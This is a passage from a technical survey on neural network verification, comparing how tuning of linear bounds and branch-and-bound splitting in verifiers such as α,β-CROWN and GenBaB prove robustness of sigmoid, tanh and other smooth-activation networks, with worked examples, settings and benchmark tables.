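Several splits together can leave a subproblem with no inputs. If the verifier cuts each neuron's interval in the example into four parts, there are 16 combinations. Four contain more than one value of x, six contain exactly one, and six are empty. For example, the combination with z₁ in [−2, −1] and z₂ in [1, 2] is empty because the two sums are always equal.

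Without multipliers, the best tangents on those intervals give a bound of −0.069, so the verifier would keep splitting a case that cannot occur. With the same multiplier β on both constraints, the extra terms add up to β(1 + x) + β(1 − x) = 2β. The bound becomes −0.069 + 2β, which grows without limit as β increases. Once β exceeds 0.035, the bound is positive and the verifier discards the subproblem.

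The earlier verifier by Xu and colleagues had no multipliers and called a linear programming solver to detect such conflicts. Wang and colleagues compared the two verifiers on three ReLU networks for CIFAR-10, with 100 properties each and a limit of one hour per property. The figures below are for their version with the simpler of two branching rules.

| Network | Average branches, without β → with β | Average time in seconds | Timeouts |
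|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 119,523 → 509,609 | 695 → 226 | 17% → 6% |
| Wide | 80,520 → 217,691 | 496 → 118 | 9% → 3% |
| Deep | 2,455 → 205 | 106 → 6 | 1% → 0% |

On the deep network, the search needed about a twelfth as many branches. On the other two networks, the average number of branches rose, but the verifier processed them much faster and finished more of the proofs. The verifiers also differ in how they tune the intervals, so β does not account for the whole improvement.

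### The number of subproblems

Splitting each of k neurons into two intervals can produce 2^k subproblems, and splitting each neuron into m intervals can produce m^k. Each subproblem needs its own bound, usually with its own tuned lines and multipliers. *Learning to Split* (2025) explains that in a ReLU network, tighter bounds in a subproblem can remove the need to split other neurons there. With sigmoid, however, the verifier may have to split the same neuron repeatedly.

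The worst case assumes that no subproblem finishes early. Suppose the task in the two-neuron example is to prove h(x) + 0.01 > 0 by cutting the range of x. Two rounds of halving give four parts. The inner two have a lower bound of −0.007 on h(x) and are finished, while the outer two have a lower bound of −0.012 and need one more cut each. The proof ends with six parts instead of eight, after 11 bound computations, counting the one for the uncut problem. Shmuel and Katz note that verifiers tighten bounds after each split to limit the growth of the search tree.

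Splitting is efficient for a single curved neuron, since cutting its interval in half reduces the error to about a quarter. It becomes less efficient when many neurons contribute to the gap. To quarter the errors of k neurons whose inputs vary independently, the verifier has to halve all k intervals, which can multiply the number of subproblems by 2^k.

### When many neurons are loose

A network that sums the outputs of 100 copies of the two-neuron example, each with its own input, still has a true output of zero. The endpoint tangents give a certified lower bound of −34.2. Tuning raises it to −5.46 without creating any subproblems, because gradient steps move all 200 lines together. Splitting one input's interval at zero then raises the bound to only −5.45, because the bounds on the other 99 pairs are as loose as before and their errors still add up in both subproblems.

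To prove that the output is above −5, the verifier would have to cut 34 of the inputs at zero. By symmetry, all subproblems with the same number of cuts have the same bound, so it cannot discard any of them early and ends up with 2³⁴, or about 17 billion. Cutting fewer inputs more finely needs far fewer subproblems, because the second halving of an interval improves the bound more than the first. Cutting eleven inputs into four parts each is enough, and creates at most 4.2 million subproblems. A person would notice that the pairs are independent and bound each one separately, but this is rarely possible in an ordinary network, because its neurons share inputs.

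Shi and colleagues saw little benefit from splitting on two MNIST networks with very loose initial bounds. On a sigmoid network with nine layers of 100 neurons, α,β-CROWN verified 62 of 100 images whether or not it used branch and bound. On a tanh network with six such layers, it verified 65 either way. They suggest that the bounds were so loose because the networks had no robustness training.

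## How GPU verifiers combine tuning with splitting

The verifier α,β-CROWN tunes its bounding lines before splitting and again in every subproblem that splitting creates. Tuning and splitting use the same GPU, so spending more time on one subproblem's lines leaves less time for further subproblems. GenBaB provides the splitting for sigmoid, tanh and other smooth functions.

### One property from start to finish

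To check whether a sigmoid network classifies one image robustly, α,β-CROWN first searches for a counterexample. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the sequence: the verifier runs an adversarial attack, then computes bounds without splitting, and uses branch and bound only if neither step settles the question. By default, the attack uses 64 random starts of 100 steps each, according to *networkVerificationOptions*, MathWorks' documentation of a MATLAB interface to the verifier.

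If the tuned bounds are positive for every rival class, the verifier has its proof and GenBaB never runs. Otherwise GenBaB sets up a pool of subproblems. Each entry is a set of pre-activation intervals, and the first entry contains the intervals from the initial phase. The search then repeats five steps:

1. Load a batch of subproblems from the pool onto the GPU.
2. Choose a neuron and a split point for each one.
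3. Create two children, which differ from the parent in that neuron's interval and in a new β constraint for the cut.
4. Tune the lines and multipliers of all the children in parallel, and compute their certified bounds.
5. Discard the children with positive bounds and return the others to the pool.

The pool of subproblems can outgrow the GPU's memory, so Shi and colleagues keep it in CPU memory and adjust the batch size to fit the GPU. Each subproblem needs about as much GPU memory as an ordinary evaluation of the network, because GenBaB does not recompute the intervals.

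By default, the library auto_LiRPA tunes a batch of subproblems by adding up their bounds and taking gradient steps to raise the sum. Each subproblem has its own α and β, so the gradient for those parameters is the same as if the verifier had tuned that subproblem alone.

In their CIFAR-10 experiments, Shi and colleagues allowed 300 seconds per image on a GTX 1080 Ti, a consumer graphics card from 2017. If a search runs out of time, the lowest bound in the pool is still a valid lower bound on h over the whole input box. Wang and colleagues also stop branch and bound early to get a tighter bound than tuning alone would give.

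Before GenBaB, Luo and colleagues combined tuning with splitting for sigmoid and tanh networks in a paper at the 2022 International Joint Conference on Neural Networks. Their method ranks neurons by how loose their linear bounds are and how much they affect the output, splits the highest-ranked ones, and tunes the bounds during the search. They reported improvements of up to 35% over CROWN. CROWN neither tunes nor splits, so this figure reflects the combined effect of both.

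### What a child inherits from its parent

A split changes one neuron's interval. The child subproblem inherits all its other intervals from its parent, so most of them date from before the first split. In the child, the verifier tunes the α of the lines used for the output bound and one β for each split made so far.

The parent's lines remain valid in the child, so the verifier can start the child's search from them. The permitted ranges of the tangent points depend only on the intervals, so they stay the same for every neuron except the one just split. If that neuron had the interval [−2, 2] and an upper line touching sigmoid at 1.2, the line is still valid on [−2, 0], but the chord joining the curve's endpoints on [−2, 0] is a tighter upper bound.

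Recomputing the other intervals would require a lower and an upper bound for every neuron after the first hidden layer. In a network with six hidden layers of 100 neurons, that is 1,000 bounds, compared with one output bound per rival class. The passes for early layers are shorter, but each bound would also need its own tuned lines to be as tight as possible. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, where a new round of propagation can take 10 seconds per subproblem. At that rate, a verifier handling subproblems one at a time would finish 30 in 300 seconds.

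When a subproblem keeps old intervals, its certified bound cannot exceed the envelope bound for those intervals, even with perfect α and β. This is why splitting only one of the two cancelling neurons in h(x) = σ(z₁) − σ(z₂) left the bound at −0.055.

Because every subproblem inherits the initial intervals, spending extra time to tighten them can help in thousands of subproblems. Wang and colleagues did this for small fully connected ReLU networks on MNIST. They used 80% of the time budget to tighten some of the intervals with a mixed-integer solver before starting branch and bound, and found that this helped. Such a solver would take too long on larger networks.

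### Refreshing the intervals cheaply

Clip-and-Verify, which is now part of α,β-CROWN, recovers some of the lost tightness without new propagation. It relies on the fact that bound propagation has already produced linear bounds on each neuron in terms of the input:

a_L · x + c_L ≤ z ≤ a_U · x + c_U.

If a subproblem requires z ≥ p, every input in it must satisfy a_U · x + c_U ≥ p. This linear constraint may rule out part of the input box. The simpler version of the method, relaxed clipping, uses a formula for each coordinate to shrink the box to the smallest one that contains all the remaining inputs, then evaluates the stored linear bounds of all neurons over the smaller box. This takes 0.3 seconds on the network where propagating the bounds again took 10 seconds.

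In the example with two cancelling neurons, the cut z₁ ≥ 0 becomes x ≥ 0. This shrinks the box from [−2, 2] to [0, 2], which also shrinks the second neuron's interval. The other part works the same way, so a single cut now raises the certified bound to −0.041.

The box does not always shrink. With two inputs between −1 and 1, the constraint x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 removes half of the square, but the smallest box around the remaining triangle is the original square. Complete clipping handles this case by minimising each neuron's linear bound directly under the constraint. For a neuron with the weighted sum 2x₁ + x₂, the lower end of the interval rises from −3 to −1, because the sum equals x₁ plus x₁ + x₂, and the constraint keeps x₁ + x₂ from being negative. The verifier finds the exact answer for one constraint by sorting a list of candidate multipliers, and handles several constraints by adjusting one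 multiplier at a time. Complete clipping takes more computation than shrinking the box once, so on large networks Zhou and colleagues apply it only to the neurons where they expect the most benefit.

Clipping works for a cut at any point p and for any activation function, so GenBaB could apply it after creating the children and before tuning them. The evidence for smooth functions is limited. All the networks in the neuron-splitting experiments use ReLU, and only a set of vision transformers also contains smooth operations such as exponentials and products. On those transformers, clipping raised the share of verified properties from 59% to 61% and cut the average time from 22 to 11 seconds. Sigmoid and tanh networks could gain more, because their neurons may need several cuts and each cut supplies another constraint. But neurons in deep layers often have loose linear bounds, which rule out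 few inputs.

### The settings that divide the time

The number and size of the gradient steps determine how long a subproblem takes. The table compares MathWorks's documented defaults with the settings for a power-flow benchmark in *GenBaB / ml4acopf /config.yaml*, which Shi published under the username zhouxingshi. The benchmark checks a network that plans the output of power plants, and its computations include sigmoid, sine and products.

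| Setting | Default | Power flow |
|---|---|---|
| Steps before splitting | 100 | 200 |
| Learning rate for α before splitting | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Steps per subproblem | 50 | 50 |
| Learning rate for α in subproblems | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Learning rate for β in subproblems | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Batch size | 64 | 64 |

MathWorks notes that the defaults also depend on the algorithm the user selects. After each step, the verifier multiplies the learning rate by a decay factor, normally 0.98. In the first phase, the rate for α therefore falls from 0.1 to about 0.013 over 100 steps.

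These numbers limit how far a line can move. auto_LiRPA's standard optimizer, Adam, moves a parameter by roughly the learning rate at each step. If every step goes in the same direction, a tangent point can travel about 4.3 in the first phase but only 0.32 in a subproblem. For sigmoid on [−2, 2], the upper line's tangent points run from 0.917 to 2, a range of 1.08. Tuning can cross this range several times in the first phase but can cover less than a third of it in a subproblem. The default settings therefore suit subproblems that start from lines that are already good, such as the parent's, and only need to correct them.

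The power-flow settings use a learning rate for α in subproblems that is 50 times the default, so the lines can move anywhere in their range. This difference suggests that no single rate works well for every problem. The library's default rate for α is 0.5, five times the verifier's rate for the first phase.

Several other options, which auto_LiRPA's *Bound Options* describes, decide when the search stops and what it returns:

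- `keep_best` returns the α, β and bound of the best step instead of the last one. It is on by default, and it matters because a gradient step can make the certified bound worse.
- `start_save_best` sets when the search begins to store its best result. At the default of 0.5, a search of 50 steps stores nothing in the first half, which saves time because the best bounds usually come later.
- `early_stop_patience` ends the search if the bounds have stopped improving, by default after 10 steps without progress. The power-flow settings raise this to 200, the full length of the first phase, so the search practically never stops for this reason.
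- `stop_criterion_func` ends the search on success. The library's default never does so, and a verifier has to supply a test, for example whether all of a subproblem's bounds exceed a threshold.
- `fix_intermediate_layer_bounds` restricts tuning to the output bound and leaves the intervals alone. It is on by default.
- `use_shared_alpha` makes all neurons in a layer use the same α when the verifier computes their intervals. It is off by default.

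Sharing α can save a lot of memory. In a network with six hidden layers of 500 neurons, it reduces the number of parameter sets from 3.75 million, one for each pair of target and earlier neurons, to 7,500. It also loosens the intervals, because the best lines differ between targets. This tradeoff matters mainly in the first phase, because once the intervals are frozen, a subproblem needs lines only for its output bounds.

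### More steps or more subproblems

*Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) defines the goal of splitting as minimising the total time spent computing bounds, and notes that the number of subproblems is often a good substitute for that time. The substitute relies on all subproblems taking about the same time, so it fails when a verifier can choose between a few slow subproblems with tight bounds and many fast ones with loose bounds.

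If a verifier can prove a subproblem with 50 gradient steps but not with 10, stopping at 10 forces it to split. If it can then prove both children with 10 steps each, the total is 30 steps. If both children also fail and it has to prove four grandchildren with 10 steps each, the total is 70. The additional 40 steps on the original subproblem are therefore worthwhile if they save two levels of splitting, but not if they save only one.

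More generally, halving the number of steps lets the verifier process twice as many subproblems in the same time, which is enough for one more split on every branch of a balanced search tree. The second half of the steps is therefore worthwhile only if it improves the bounds more than that split would. This is most likely near the start of the search, when many neurons have loose lines and one gradient step can move all of them. In the network made of 100 copies of the cancelling pair, tuning raised the bound from −34.2 to −5.46, while the first split added only 0.01. Later in the search, the most important intervals are narrow and good starting lines are available, so additional steps improve the bounds less. The default settings follow this pattern, with twice as many steps before splitting as in each subproblem.

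If a subproblem's envelope bound is below zero, no number of tuning steps can prove it, whatever the settings, and splitting it at once would be better. The verifier cannot identify these subproblems in advance because it does not compute the envelope bound. Stopping when progress stalls is a way to detect them that takes little computation, and the child subproblems can still start from the lines found so far.

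In published comparisons on ReLU networks, verifiers that solve many quick subproblems do better. Wang and colleagues collected these results for the smallest of three CIFAR-10 networks, using 100 properties and a limit of one hour per property. BaBSR and FSB are rules for choosing which neuron to split. The last column is the average number of branches divided by the average time.

| Verifier | Average branches | Average time in seconds | Timeouts | Branches per second |
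|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programming with BaBSR | 1,021 | 2,368 | 36% | 0.4 |
| Tighter relaxation on a GPU with BaBSR | 12,005 | 382 | 7% | 31 |
| β-CROWN with BaBSR | 509,609 | 226 | 6% | 2,254 |
| β-CROWN with FSB | 208,018 | 118 | 3% | 1,759 |

The verifier with the tighter relaxation needed about one fortieth as many branches as β-CROWN with the same splitting rule, but it took longer. The last two rows show that choosing neurons better saves time. FSB spends longer on each choice and so processes fewer branches per second, but it halves the total time. Different teams measured the first two results on their own hardware, so the exact ratios are unreliable, but hardware alone can't explain a 70-fold difference in speed.

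At the extreme, a verifier doesn't tune at all. MathWorks reproduces the settings that α,β-CROWN's developers use for ACAS Xu, a set of small ReLU networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. With these settings, the verifier skips the first phase, uses plain CROWN bounds and processes batches of 1,000. It splits the input box instead of hidden neurons, which is practical because the networks have only five inputs. In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, α,β-CROWN processed about seven million subproblems in 281 seconds on this benchmark, or roughly 25,000 per second.

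Tuning is probably more useful relative to splitting for smooth functions than for ReLU. A split removes all of a ReLU neuron's relaxation error but only part of a sigmoid neuron's, and a sigmoid neuron often has two adjustable bounding lines, while a ReLU neuron has one. The comparisons above use only ReLU networks, so they do not test this. A direct test would vary the number of tuning steps per subproblem on sigmoid and tanh networks while keeping the time limit fixed.

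### Choosing the neuron and the point

GenBaB chooses which neuron to split by estimating the output bounds that each possible split would give. For each candidate, it redraws the neuron's bounding lines, then replaces the neuron's weighted sum with a stored linear bound in terms of the input instead of propagating bounds through the earlier layers. It takes the split point from a table, computed once per network, that lists the best point for each interval with ends between −5 and 5.

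The table takes under a minute to compute for a sigmoid or tanh network and fills 4 megabytes. For functions of two variables, such as products, it takes up 800 megabytes even with a step size ten times as large. If the table has no valid point for an interval, GenBaB splits the interval in the middle. When a neuron feeds several nonlinear functions, as an LSTM's memory does, the table uses the total area for all of them.

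"Best" here means that the two new pairs of lines enclose the least total area. Tuning then optimizes a different objective, which can favor a different cut. For sigmoid on [−2, 2], CROWN's lines enclose an area of 0.219. A cut at zero reduces it to 0.163 and a cut at 1.2 reduces it to 0.151, so the least-area rule selects 1.2 (or −1.2, by symmetry).

In the example with two cancelling neurons, this looks like a mistake. If the verifier cuts both neurons at zero, tuned lines give a bound of −0.041. If it cuts both at 1.2, the part [−2, 1.2] still has a bound of −0.055, the same as before the cut. By default, α,β-CROWN scores a split by the worse of its two parts, so it would score the cut at 1.2 as no improvement.

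The least-area rule gives a worse bound than cutting at zero after one cut, but a better one after two. Its second cut splits [−2, 1.2] near −1, which leaves a middle part that is almost symmetrical about zero. Two nearly parallel lines fit the curve closely there, and the overall bound with three parts rises to −0.015. When the first cut is at zero, the bound with three parts is still −0.041, because one of the two halves remains uncut.

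GenBaB can check its estimates before committing to a split. An optional filter shortlists candidates and computes more accurate bounds for them, much as FSB does for ReLU. The filter is off by default, but the power-flow settings turn it on with 200 candidates. Each check takes GPU time that the verifier could otherwise use to tune bounds or process more subproblems.

The filter still evaluates only one split ahead. Lookahead branching, which Davis and colleagues added to α,β-CROWN in 2026, tries two successive splits for each of 15 candidate neurons and scores the results. It does this only in the first five rounds of the search, when a bad choice affects the most subproblems, and then returns to FSB. On six sets of image-classification problems, it cut the average time by 8% to 22% on properties that needed branch and bound and solved two more properties in total.

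Looking two splits ahead would reveal the benefit of the cut at 1.2, but Davis and colleagues define the method for the two phases of a ReLU neuron and test it on ReLU networks. A version for sigmoid or tanh would have to try parts of an interval instead, possibly with several split points per neuron, which would multiply the number of trial bounds. Until someone builds one, GenBaB still chooses its splits for smooth functions one at a time.

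## How much tuning can replace splitting in measured results

The idea that tuning can replace splitting covers three different claims:

- Tuning makes splitting unnecessary, so a verifier with well-tuned lines gains nothing from branch and bound.
- Tuning settles most instances, and only the rest need splitting.
- Tuning reduces the number of splits that a proof needs.

The most useful measurements for S-shaped functions come from Shi and colleagues, who tested GenBaB on more than 20 networks. Their results indicate that splitting is sometimes necessary. Whether tuning settles most instances depends on how hard they are. The evidence on the number of splits is mostly indirect.

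### The design of the GenBaB tests

The tests compare three versions of one verifier by the number of instances each proves, where an instance is one image and the property to prove about it. Vanilla CROWN uses fixed lines and never splits. α,β-CROWN with branch and bound switched off tunes the lines but doesn't split. GenBaB both tunes and splits.

The eight MNIST networks and their values of ε come from earlier papers, and the counts cover the first 100 test images. For CIFAR-10, Shi and colleagues trained their own networks on adversarial examples with ε = 1/255. They discarded every image that vanilla CROWN could already verify or for which an attack found a counterexample, and kept up to 100 of the others. GenBaB ran for up to 300 seconds per instance on one GTX 1080 Ti.

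Because of this filter, fixed lines score zero on CIFAR-10, and the remaining images are all fairly hard. The MNIST counts include easy images. For MNIST, the number of instances where the attacks find no counterexample is an upper limit on how many can be verified, since no correct verifier can prove an instance that has a counterexample. The true limit may be lower, because attacks can miss counterexamples.

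### Sigmoid and tanh on MNIST

In the table, 6×100 means six layers of 100 neurons.

| Network | ε | Fixed lines | Tuned lines | Tuned lines and splitting | No counterexample found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, 6×100 | 0.015 | 53 | 62 | 71 | 93 |
| Sigmoid, 6×200 | 0.012 | 63 | 81 | 83 | 99 |
| Sigmoid, 9×100 | 0.015 | 49 | 62 | 62 | 92 |
| Sigmoid, convolutional | 0.014 | 65 | 84 | 92 | 97 |
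| Tanh, 6×100 | 0.006 | 18 | 65 | 65 | 94 |
| Tanh, 6×200 | 0.002 | 24 | 72 | 78 | 97 |
| Tanh, 9×100 | 0.006 | 44 | 58 | 59 | 96 |
| Tanh, convolutional | 0.005 | 55 | 69 | 75 | 98 |
| Total | | 371 | 553 | 585 | 766 |

Tuning adds 182 proofs to those from fixed lines, and splitting adds another 32. Of all the instances that GenBaB proves, 95% need no splitting. If these eight networks were the only evidence, it would be reasonable to say that tuning is enough to prove most of the instances that current methods can prove.

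Tuning the bounds doesn't make splitting unnecessary. Splitting produced new proofs on six of the eight networks. On the other two it produced none, but tuning hadn't resolved every image there either, since 30 and 29 images remained open after both methods.

The gain from tuning also depends partly on which fixed lines it starts from. DeepPoly, another verifier with fixed lines and no splitting, uses different lines from CROWN's for sigmoid and tanh. It proved 38 images on the 6×100 tanh network, where CROWN proved 18, but 18 on the 9×100 tanh network, where CROWN proved 44. Taking the better result on each network raises the total for fixed lines from 371 to 406 and lowers the gain from tuning to 147.

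PRIMA, which adds joint constraints on groups of neurons, proved 444 instances in total. Tuned lines did better on all eight networks, although PRIMA can in principle exceed the limit that applies to single-neuron lines. Shi and colleagues took the PRIMA and DeepPoly figures from an earlier paper, so those results came from different hardware than the tuned-line results.

### Harder instances on CIFAR-10

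Shi and colleagues ran an ablation on 100 CIFAR-10 instances per network, adding the parts of GenBaB one at a time. Plain splitting cuts each interval in the middle and chooses which neuron to split by a rule adapted from BaBSR, which was designed for ReLU. The next version replaces that rule with GenBaB's own, and the full version also takes its split points from the precomputed table.

| Activation | Networks | Tuned lines | With plain splitting | With GenBaB's choice of neuron | Full GenBaB |
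|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 4 | 126 | 138 | 193 | 196 |
| Tanh | 2 | 31 | 42 | 58 | 59 |
| Sine | 3 | 10 | 24 | 111 | 117 |
| GELU | 3 | 104 | 157 | 169 | 186 |

On the six sigmoid and tanh networks, tuning verified 157 instances and splitting added 98, so tuning accounts for 62% of the proofs, compared with 95% on MNIST. Part of the drop comes from the filter, which removes instances that fixed lines can prove. Applying the same filter to the MNIST results leaves 214 proofs, 182 of them (85%) from tuning. The rest of the difference must come from the networks, the images or the training.

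The second claim also depends on which instances are counted, because tuning settles most of them only if the easy ones are included. Among the MNIST instances that fixed lines could not prove and for which no attack succeeded, tuning settled 46%. On CIFAR-10, it settled 26% of such instances for sigmoid and tanh, 35% for GELU and 3% for sine.

Splitting increased the number of verified instances on all 12 of these networks and on a larger GELU network with residual connections, which pass a layer's input around the layer and add it to the output. On the larger network at ε = 2/255, tuning verified 24 instances and GenBaB verified 74.

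### A poor choice of neuron makes tuning look sufficient

On the 4×100 sigmoid network, tuned lines verified 28 instances. Plain splitting raised this to 34, and the full method raised it to 58. Testing only plain splitting would therefore have understated how much splitting can add once the lines are tuned.

The choice of which neuron to split accounts for almost all of the difference and alone brings the count to 57. The rule adapted from BaBSR estimates the effect of a split by propagating bounds back only to the layer before the neuron, then ignores the remaining linear terms. GenBaB's rule uses stored linear bounds to keep those terms, so it picks neurons whose errors matter more for the output.

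Across the six sigmoid and tanh networks, plain splitting adds 23 proofs, a better choice of neuron adds 71 more, and better split points add only 4. By this measure, the choice of split point seems to matter little for these functions. It matters more for GELU, where plain splitting adds 53 proofs, the better choice of neuron adds 12, and the better split points add 17. On the largest GELU network, the better neuron rule with midpoint splits gave 36 proofs, slightly fewer than the 39 from plain splitting, and using the table of split points brought the count back to 39.

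Any estimate of how far tuning can replace splitting therefore depends on the splitting method. A better splitting rule than GenBaB's could lower tuning's share again, while a better search for the bounding lines could raise it, since the searches described earlier sometimes stop well short of the best lines.

### Why the results range from no gain to fifteenfold

On the 6×100 tanh network for MNIST, the verifier proved robustness for 65 images both with and without splitting. On the 4×100 sine network for CIFAR-10, splitting raised the number from 4 to 60.

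Shi and colleagues attribute the tanh network's result to very loose initial bounds. Tuning, which moves all the lines at once, raised the number of verified images from 18 to 65, but the remaining images would probably have needed too many splits. The size of ε probably matters too, since splitting verified six more images on the 6×200 tanh network, which is wider but was tested with an ε only a third as large.

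A fairer comparison for the sine network is the 4×100 tanh network for CIFAR-10, which has the same shape and the same ε. Tuning verified 25 instances on the tanh network, and GenBaB verified 49. GenBaB's count for the sine network was not much higher, at 60, but tuning could verify only a small fraction of that number, compared with about half for tanh.

Shi and colleagues say that GenBaB helps most with more strongly nonlinear functions. For example, tanh is almost flat on the interval [2, 3], and the chord between its endpoints is at most about 0.007 below the curve. For sine, the chord is up to 0.074 below, about ten times as much. Both functions are concave on this interval, so the chord is the only tight lower line and tuning can't improve it. Splitting the sine neuron's interval at 2.5 reduces the largest gap to 0.024. Tanh has such gaps mainly near zero, but sine keeps bending however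 large the weighted sum gets, in either direction, so many more neurons can have errors that only splitting can reduce.

### Larger perturbations

Shi and colleagues also tested 4×100 networks for CIFAR-10 at larger values of ε. Each entry gives the number of instances verified with tuned lines alone, then with both tuning and splitting.

| Activation | ε = 1/255 | ε = 2/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
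| Sigmoid | 28 → 58 | 33 → 56 | 16 → 37 |
| Tanh | 25 → 49 | 15 → 26 | 11 → 19 |
| Sine | 4 → 60 | 11 → 65 | 2 → 22 |
| GELU | 44 → 82 | 39 → 65 | 34 → 35 |
| Total | 101 → 249 | 98 → 212 | 63 → 113 |

The additional proofs from splitting fall from 148 to 114 and then to 50, while the number from tuning falls more slowly, as expected if larger input boxes widen many intervals at once. But the columns don't isolate the effect of ε. Tuned lines verified more sigmoid and sine instances at 2/255 than at 1/255, which would be very unlikely with the same networks and images, because a proof for the larger box also covers the smaller one.

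Even so, splitting more than doubles the number of sigmoid proofs at ε = 8/255, so it can still help a lot on a larger box. For GELU at the same ε, it adds only one proof.

### Transformers and other mixed networks

The largest totals for splitting come from four vision transformers, which classify images by dividing them into patches and applying attention. Of the 300 instances for which no attack succeeded, tuned lines verified 22 and GenBaB verified 242. Taken at face value, these totals mean that splitting accounted for more than 90% of the verified instances.

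These transformers also contain ReLU neurons, and Shi and colleagues ran a version that splits only those, which verified 235 instances. Splitting the smooth operations therefore added only 7 of the 220 extra proofs. The transformer results are strong evidence for splitting ReLU neurons after tuning, but they provide very little evidence about sigmoid or tanh.

Results on the power-flow benchmark were similar. Tuning proved 16 of the 22 instances without a known counterexample, and GenBaB proved all 22. Splitting only the ReLU neurons proved 18 or 21, depending on the rule for choosing which neurons to split. Proving all 22 required splitting the smooth functions too, but with the better rule this added only one proof.

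LSTMs are a better test of sigmoid and tanh. On an MNIST model, splitting raised the verified count from 82 to 84, with an upper limit of 98. On two harder CIFAR-10 models, it raised the combined total from 25 to 34 out of 200. These gains are much smaller than those on the feed-forward networks. Each LSTM has only 32 or 64 hidden neurons, but it applies them repeatedly, so errors can build up over the sequence as they do over the layers of a deep network.

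Across three single-layer attention networks for MNIST, the share of splitting grows with network size. The counts are out of 500 images and include easy ones.

| Network | Specialised fixed bounds | Tuned lines | Tuned lines and splitting | No counterexample found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 406 | 444 | 450 | 463 |
| Medium | 358 | 388 | 455 | 479 |
| Big | 206 | 176 | 232 | 482 |

The specialised bounds come from an earlier method for softmax, the function that turns attention scores into weights. On the big network they verify 30 more images than tuned lines do, without any tuning. α,β-CROWN builds softmax from simpler operations, as it does Swish, and this decomposition probably loses accuracy that tuning can't recover. Splitting recovers enough of that accuracy for α,β-CROWN to overtake the specialised bounds, but it might have needed fewer splits if it had started with better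 bounds.

### Splitting with fixed lines

None of the GenBaB tests uses splitting without tuning. The nearest comparison is VeriNet, Henriksen and Lomuscio's verifier, which splits sigmoid and tanh neurons but uses fixed minimum-area linear bounds.

VeriNet scores each neuron by how much its relaxation error affects the output bounds, then splits the highest-scoring one. It cuts at the midpoint of the neuron's output range instead of its input range. For sigmoid on [−3, 1], the outputs run from 0.047 to 0.731, so the cut is at z ≈ −0.45, where sigmoid equals 0.389, rather than at the input midpoint of −1. VeriNet adds the cut to a linear programme that looks for a possible counterexample, and if the programme has no solution, that part of the problem is verified.

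Shi and colleagues ran VeriNet on six of their MNIST networks. On the three sigmoid networks it verified 65, 81 and 56 images, very close to the 62, 81 and 62 from tuning alone. On the three tanh networks it was far behind, with 31, 30 and 16 against 65, 72 and 58. The totals, with the other versions for comparison, are:

| Three networks of each kind | CROWN: fixed lines | VeriNet: fixed lines and splitting | α,β-CROWN: tuned lines | GenBaB: tuned lines and splitting |
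|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 165 | 202 | 205 | 216 |
| Tanh | 86 | 77 | 195 | 202 |

The sigmoid row suggests that tuning and splitting largely prove the same additional instances. VeriNet proves 37 more instances than CROWN, tuned lines prove 40 more, and the combination proves 51 more. If VeriNet were just CROWN with splitting, either method alone would give about three quarters of the joint gain. Shi and colleagues always add tuning first, so their counts credit tuning with every instance that either method could have settled. Splitting would get a much larger share of the credit if it were added first.

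In the tanh row, VeriNet found fewer proofs than CROWN, and fewer than DeepPoly on each of the three networks, even though neither CROWN nor DeepPoly splits. Something other than the choice between tuning and splitting must therefore explain the tanh results.

A likely cause is the way VeriNet propagates bounds. For each neuron it keeps one linear expression, calculated from the lower lines of earlier neurons, and a list of errors. A neuron's error is the largest distance between its two lines on the interval. This in effect replaces the upper line with the lower line shifted up by that distance, which makes the upper bound looser if the two lines have different slopes.

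For tanh on [0, 4], the lower line is the chord, with slope 0.250, and the least-area upper line is the tangent at 2, with slope 0.071. They are furthest apart at zero, by 0.823. Shifting the chord up by this amount raises it to 1.82 at 4, where the original upper line is at 1.11 and tanh itself is just below 1. For sigmoid on the same interval, the shifted line reaches 1.15 and the original upper line 1.09. Tanh loses far more tightness because it flattens sooner, so the slopes of its two lines differ more. Splitting would reduce this loss, but the search first has to make up for it.

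The two verifiers also use different solvers and hardware. VeriNet runs its linear programmes on CPU cores, while α,β-CROWN tunes and bounds batches of subproblems on a GPU. This makes VeriNet's close result on sigmoid quite impressive, and a GPU verifier that split with fixed lines might do better than VeriNet. Shi and colleagues have no VeriNet counts for the convolutional or CIFAR-10 networks because the company that sells VeriNet's solver declined their request for an academic licence.

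Henriksen and Lomuscio compared VeriNet with and without splitting on sigmoid and tanh networks of 3,000 hidden neurons, allowing up to an hour per image. VeriNet verified many more images than DeepPoly, which they attributed mainly to its least-area lines rather than to splitting.

### Errors in the verifiers themselves

A version of the verifier Marabou that refines its bounds in response to false counterexamples verified 65 images on the 6×100 sigmoid network, slightly more than tuned lines did, but fewer than they did on the 6×200 and convolutional sigmoid networks. It reportedly verified 96 of the 100 images on the 9×100 network, but attacks found counterexamples for 8 of the 100, so at least four of the proofs must be wrong.

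*SoundnessBench* (2024) tests verifiers for false proofs, using networks trained to contain hidden counterexamples. It found bugs in α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou. None of the verifiers gave a false proof on the benchmark's fully connected networks or on several of its convolutional ones, which are the closest to the sigmoid and tanh networks here. A few false proofs would hardly change the GenBaB totals, but some versions differ by only one or two instances.

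### The comparison nobody has run

A verifier can use fixed or tuned linear bounds, with or without splitting. Shi and colleagues tested three of these four combinations in one verifier. They left out splitting with fixed bounds, the combination most relevant to the claim that tuning reduces the number of splits.

Tuning can replace splitting on some instances. On the MNIST networks, 182 instances could be proved with tuned lines but not with CROWN's. A verifier using CROWN's lines would have to split at least once on each of these, and tuning removes that need. It is unknown how many splits this saves or how tuning affects instances that need splitting either way.

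α,β-CROWN can already run without gradient steps, so the missing test would mainly take computing time. It would run all four combinations on the same GPU with the same time limit, and would report the number of subproblems as well as the number of proofs.

In Shi and colleagues' plots of proofs against running time, the tuned version without splitting finds its proofs early and leaves the remaining time unused, while GenBaB keeps finding more. The two are therefore not compared at equal running time. More gradient steps or new starting lines might let the tuned version find further proofs, up to the limit set by the envelopes. A longer time limit, or a newer GPU than the 2017 card in these tests, would probably favour splitting, because GenBaB could work through more subproblems.

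Three studies from 2026 come close to this test. Kern and colleagues varied the tuning on sigmoid and tanh networks but did no splitting.

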